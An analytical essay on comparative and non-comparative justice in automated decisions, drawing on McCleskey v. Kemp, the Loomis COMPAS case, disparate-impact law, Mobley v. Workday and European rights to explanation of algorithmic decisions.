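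Equal protection also leaves out many comparative complaints. When Grace Olech asked a village in Illinois to connect her home to the water supply, the village demanded a 33-foot easement, although it had asked other owners for only 15 feet. In 2000 the Supreme Court let her sue for unequal treatment even though she did not claim to belong to any disadvantaged group. Eight years later, in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture*, the Court refused to extend this right to public employees, because some decisions depend on individual discretion. It gave the example of a traffic officer who can stop only some speeding drivers. A driver who is stopped has no constitutional complaint unless the officer chose by race, sex or some other forbidden ground. Ana, who paid 100 for parking illegally while Boris paid 50, would probably lose too.

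### McCleskey and the Georgia murder cases

In 1978 a court in Fulton County, Georgia, convicted Warren McCleskey, a Black man, of two armed robberies and a murder, and sentenced him to death. The murder victim was a white police officer who died during the robbery of a store, according to Capital Punishment in Context's *McCleskey v. Kemp*. McCleskey challenged the sentence with a study, led by the law professor David Baldus, of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s.

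| Defendant | Victim | Share of cases ending in a death sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Black | White | 22% |
| White | White | 8% |
| White | Black | 3% |
| Black | Black | 1% |

Some of these differences could have come from the crimes themselves, so Baldus and his colleagues adjusted for 39 other features of the cases. The odds of a death sentence were still 4.3 times as high when the victim was white.

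The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against McCleskey by five votes to four in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). The majority assumed that the study was statistically valid but held that, to win under equal protection, he had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case had acted with discriminatory purpose. He had offered no evidence specific to his case. He also argued that his sentence was cruel and unusual punishment under the Eighth Amendment. The Court held that the study showed at most a discrepancy that appeared to correlate with race, not a constitutionally significant risk of bias.

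McCleskey relied on comparative justice, since he argued that Georgia would probably have spared him if he had killed a Black man. The majority also treated the alleged wrong as comparative, because it required proof of discrimination in his own case and didn't ask whether he deserved to die. A court can require evidence about an individual without applying a non-comparative standard, just as other customers' repayment records could be evidence about Nadia without being part of what she was due.

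The proof the majority wanted was almost impossible to get. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, calculated from the study that six of every eleven people sentenced to death for killing a white victim would have been spared if the victim had been Black. If that is right, McCleskey was more likely than not one of them. But nobody could say which defendants these were, because each jury heard one case and did not have to give its reasons. Ben-David and colleagues' point about statistical parity applies here too, since the disparity is visible only in the full list of cases, not in any single defendant's file.

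The majority let McCleskey's death sentence stand, and Georgia executed him in 1991. The majority worried that accepting the study would expose every sentence in the country to similar challenges. It also argued that juries need discretion, which can spare a defendant as well as condemn him. Both points concern what the courts could manage, and neither gives much reason to think the condemned men had received equal treatment. Van den Haag's argument in defence of *Furman*'s losing side, that a murderer's guilt doesn't depend on who else escapes punishment, would have been a more direct reply.

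Part of the majority's reasoning does not apply to algorithms. Georgia's death sentences came from many different juries, whereas one program may score every defendant in a state. An investigator can also rerun the program with only the defendant's race changed, which nobody can do with a jury. That test might prove what McCleskey couldn't. It would not help against a program that never receives race as an input but has a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, as COMPAS did in ProPublica's analysis. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), unequal results alone have not been enough to violate the equal protection clause.

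### Loomis and the right to an individual sentence

Eric Loomis objected to a COMPAS score on other grounds. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His COMPAS report rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge cited the score, the seriousness of the crime, and Loomis's record in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

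Loomis argued that the judge's use of his COMPAS score had denied him due process in three ways. He could not check the score's accuracy because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. The judge had relied on group data, which Loomis said violated his right to an individualised sentence. COMPAS also took account of his sex. All three complaints would stand even if Wisconsin had treated every defendant the same way, so they were non-comparative.

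The court ruled against him without dissent. On accuracy, it noted that the report listed 21 questions and answers, such as the number of his earlier arrests (12), which he could check and dispute. He could not, however, challenge the weight that COMPAS gave those answers in the score.

On the second argument, the court accepted that COMPAS identifies groups of high-risk offenders, "not a particular high-risk individual". Wisconsin warned in its own guidance that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision would score medium or high for violence even if he had never committed a violent offence. It expected staff to disagree with the score in about 10 per cent of cases. The court held that a judge may not treat the score as the determinative factor but may still consider it as one factor among several, because more information helps in reaching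 an individual sentence.

This is a reasonable view of evidence, since judges also generalise from other offenders, but the court's conditions are difficult to apply. A judge may use the score to assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, but not to decide whether he goes to prison. For a defendant like Loomis, those are nearly the same question, since the alternative to probation was prison.

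The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The score could legitimately help the judge choose within a range of sentences that those reasons support, or set conditions such as drug testing. Otherwise, the score seems to add nothing if the other reasons are sufficient, and the judge has relied on it too heavily if they aren't. In Loomis's case, the trial judge said he would have given the same sentence without the score, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that the sentence would not have been challenged if the judge had not used it.

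The argument about sex came closest to a comparative complaint. Loomis cited *Craig v. Boren*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's beer law despite accurate statistics about young men. But the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that he had not brought an equal protection claim, so it considered only whether the use of sex had made his own sentence improper. It decided that including sex made the scores more accurate for both men and women, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on sex in sentencing him. Greater accuracy is a good answer to a defendant who says that his score is wrong about him, but a much weaker one if he says that a woman with the same record would have scored lower.

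The court addressed race only by requiring future reports to warn judges that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rated minority offenders as high-risk. It did not explain what a judge should do about the warning. The warning concerns a comparative problem, but a judge with one defendant and one score cannot correct it, since he cannot tell whether that score is too high because of race.

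### Unequal results under employment law

American civil rights statutes allow more challenges to unequal results, known as disparate impact claims, than the Constitution does. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could break the law, even without meaning to discriminate, by requiring a diploma or test score that excluded far more Black applicants than white ones and had no proven connection to the job.

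A disparate impact claim starts by comparing groups. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. If the loan example were a hiring test, group B's rate of 38 per cent would be 68 per cent of group A's 56 per cent, well below that threshold. The employer can still win by showing that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business, unless the applicants identify a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

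The law therefore combines a comparison between groups with a question about whether the test itself is justified. That question resembles Rosa's objection that a hospital bill is no reason to refuse her a loan, but she can raise it under disparate-impact law only if the practice falls more heavily on a protected group. An employer who rejects people for a pointless reason doesn't have to justify it under this law if people of every race are rejected equally often.

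*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) shows that such a claim can also protect individuals from a group remedy. Black candidates for promotion in a state agency passed a written test at 68 per cent of the white rate. The state then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white ones, and argued that the final figures were fair. The Court rejected this defence because promoting some Black employees did not make up for a discriminatory test that had excluded others. An inspector who checked only the final figures for statistical parity would have found no disadvantage to Black candidates and missed those excluded by the test.

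The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to eliminate disparate impact from civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC, which enforces employment discrimination law, had also deleted its guidance on assessing algorithms for adverse impact.

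The order presents disparate impact as a threat to merit, because employers who fear a lawsuit may choose people by race to keep their figures equal. Employers can feel that pressure, and an applicant who loses a job because of it has a good complaint. But a test with no connection to the job doesn't reward merit either, and *Griggs* prohibited such tests. An employer whose test measures ability already has a defence.

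An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, an analysis by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, predicts more private lawsuits and more claims by state agencies. States and cities have added their own rules. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. New York City requires an annual audit of some automated hiring tools, and employers must publish how selection rates compare by sex and by race. The city sets no minimum standard for these rates, so an employer can comply even if the published figures show a large disparity.

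### Mobley v. Workday

The largest test of these rules for AI is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's tools and, according to Fisher Phillips, says he was rejected every time.

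Mobley's own record can't prove much. If an ordinary applicant has a 2 per cent chance of success with each application, and the results are independent, about 13 in every 100 people who send 100 applications will be rejected every time. To show discrimination, Mobley needs to know what happened to other applicants.

Workday replied that it doesn't hire anyone for its customers. The court agreed that Workday was not an employment agency. But it let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because the employers had plausibly delegated the job of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). In June 2026 the judge also refused to dismiss claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out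 Of AI Bias Suit*.

In May 2025 the judge, Rita Lin, gave preliminary permission for a nationwide group claim by applicants aged 40 and over. Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* explains that she treated Workday's system for scoring, sorting, ranking or screening applicants as a unified policy, and its effect on older people as a question common to all of them. Differences in the applicants' qualifications did not prevent the group claim from proceeding at this early stage. Unlike McCleskey, who faced the separate judgments of many juries, these applicants could at least allege that a single system had judged them all.

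Workday has disputed whether the age discrimination statute protects job applicants from disparate impact. In January 2026, it argued that two federal appeals courts had held that the statute does not, HR Dive reported. The AARP Foundation, part of an advocacy group for older Americans, asked to file a brief on the other side, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026). The age claim was still before Judge Lin in November.

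By then more than 15,000 people had joined. On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the group and to refuse to certify further classes, which it said could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that, for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. Workday also argues that they describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether they applied to the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature or to the nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that the two sides exchanged did not include it. The court has made no findings on these points, and a hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

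The missing ages are a serious problem for a comparative claim because, as Kiviat observed, such a claim depends on labelled records. Age discrimination is harder to prove when a company never records ages.

Breaking up the group would leave the applicants' complaints comparative. Each applicant would still have to show how the software treated people of different ages, and pay for that analysis alone. A claim that the software had misread one person's qualifications would be easier to bring individually, but it is not an age discrimination claim.

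### European rights against automated decisions

European law gives individuals more to rely on when they have only their own case. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

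Like other claims to a human decision, this right is non-comparative. Its weak point is the word "solely", because a company could argue that it only produces a score and leaves the decision to somebody else. The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it to decide whether to deal with the person. Hedden's separation of prediction from decision is sound in theory, but the court saw that people would lose their protection if a bureau and a bank could each disclaim the decision.

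The regulation also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025, the same court explained what this means. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The court held that she could ask the scoring company to explain how it had used her personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand them. The court suggested that the company might tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

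Dun & Bradstreet had invoked trade secrets, as the makers of COMPAS did in Wisconsin, but the European judges did not let that settle the matter. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A rule like that would have helped Loomis, who could check his 12 arrests but could not learn from anyone outside the company how much they had added to his score.

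Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act adds a further right, to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most of the AI systems that the act lists as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending and public benefits. People can use this right if such a decision significantly affects them in a way that they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If they ask, the organisation that used the system must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover a decision that a loan officer made herself after consulting a score. The act set the right to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties on high-risk systems, which are in a separate chapter from Article 86.

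Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that refuse a loan to give the applicant their specific principal reasons, at least on request, even when they use a complicated algorithm. If Rosa's bank tells her that the reason was an unpaid debt in collection, she can check whether the debt is hers, but the bank does not have to explain why a hospital bill should count against her.

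### What an explanation must contain

What an applicant needs to know depends on her complaint.

| Her complaint | What she needs to know | Where the information is |
|---|---|---|
| "You recorded my debts wrongly" | The facts used about her | Her own file |
| "A hospital bill is no reason to refuse me" | Which facts lowered her score, and why the bank thinks they matter | Her own file and the bank's policy |
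| "You lent to someone just like me" | The rule the bank applied and how similar applicants fared | Other people's files |
| "You refuse my group too often" | Approval and error rates for each group | Records of all the applicants |

For a non-comparative complaint, the explanation has to connect Rosa's facts to the result, and the result to a standard she can dispute. Telling her that her score was 0.8 and the threshold was 0.85 doesn't do this, because it shows neither what lowered her score nor why a loan should require 0.85. The European court's suggestion is a better start. If the bank tells Rosa that it would have approved her without the hospital bill, she knows what to argue about. She still needs the bank's reason for counting the bill, which the suggestion doesn't supply.

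She can learn almost nothing about comparative justice from the same explanation. Suppose a bank tells two applicants that each would have got a loan with 3,000 more in income. Both statements can be true even if the bank gave a loan to a third applicant with the same record and income.

There is an exception when a company must tell an applicant what it would have decided with different data about her. She can then ask what it would have decided if the data had listed her as a man. The answer shows whether the system would have treated a man with the same record better, without requiring anyone else's file. It won't reveal discrimination that works through other facts, such as a gap in employment that mostly affects mothers, because those facts stay the same when only the entry for sex changes.

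Finding that kind of discrimination requires comparing many people's results, and an individual's right to an explanation doesn't give her access to their records. Privacy is a good reason to withhold those records from her, but it doesn't prevent a regulator or court from examining them. Under the European ruling, disputed information about third parties already goes to a regulator or court, but only to decide what one person may see. A regulator that could also examine the whole set of decisions could tell an applicant how her group had fared, or confirm that the bank had applied the same threshold to everyone, without showing her anyone else's file.
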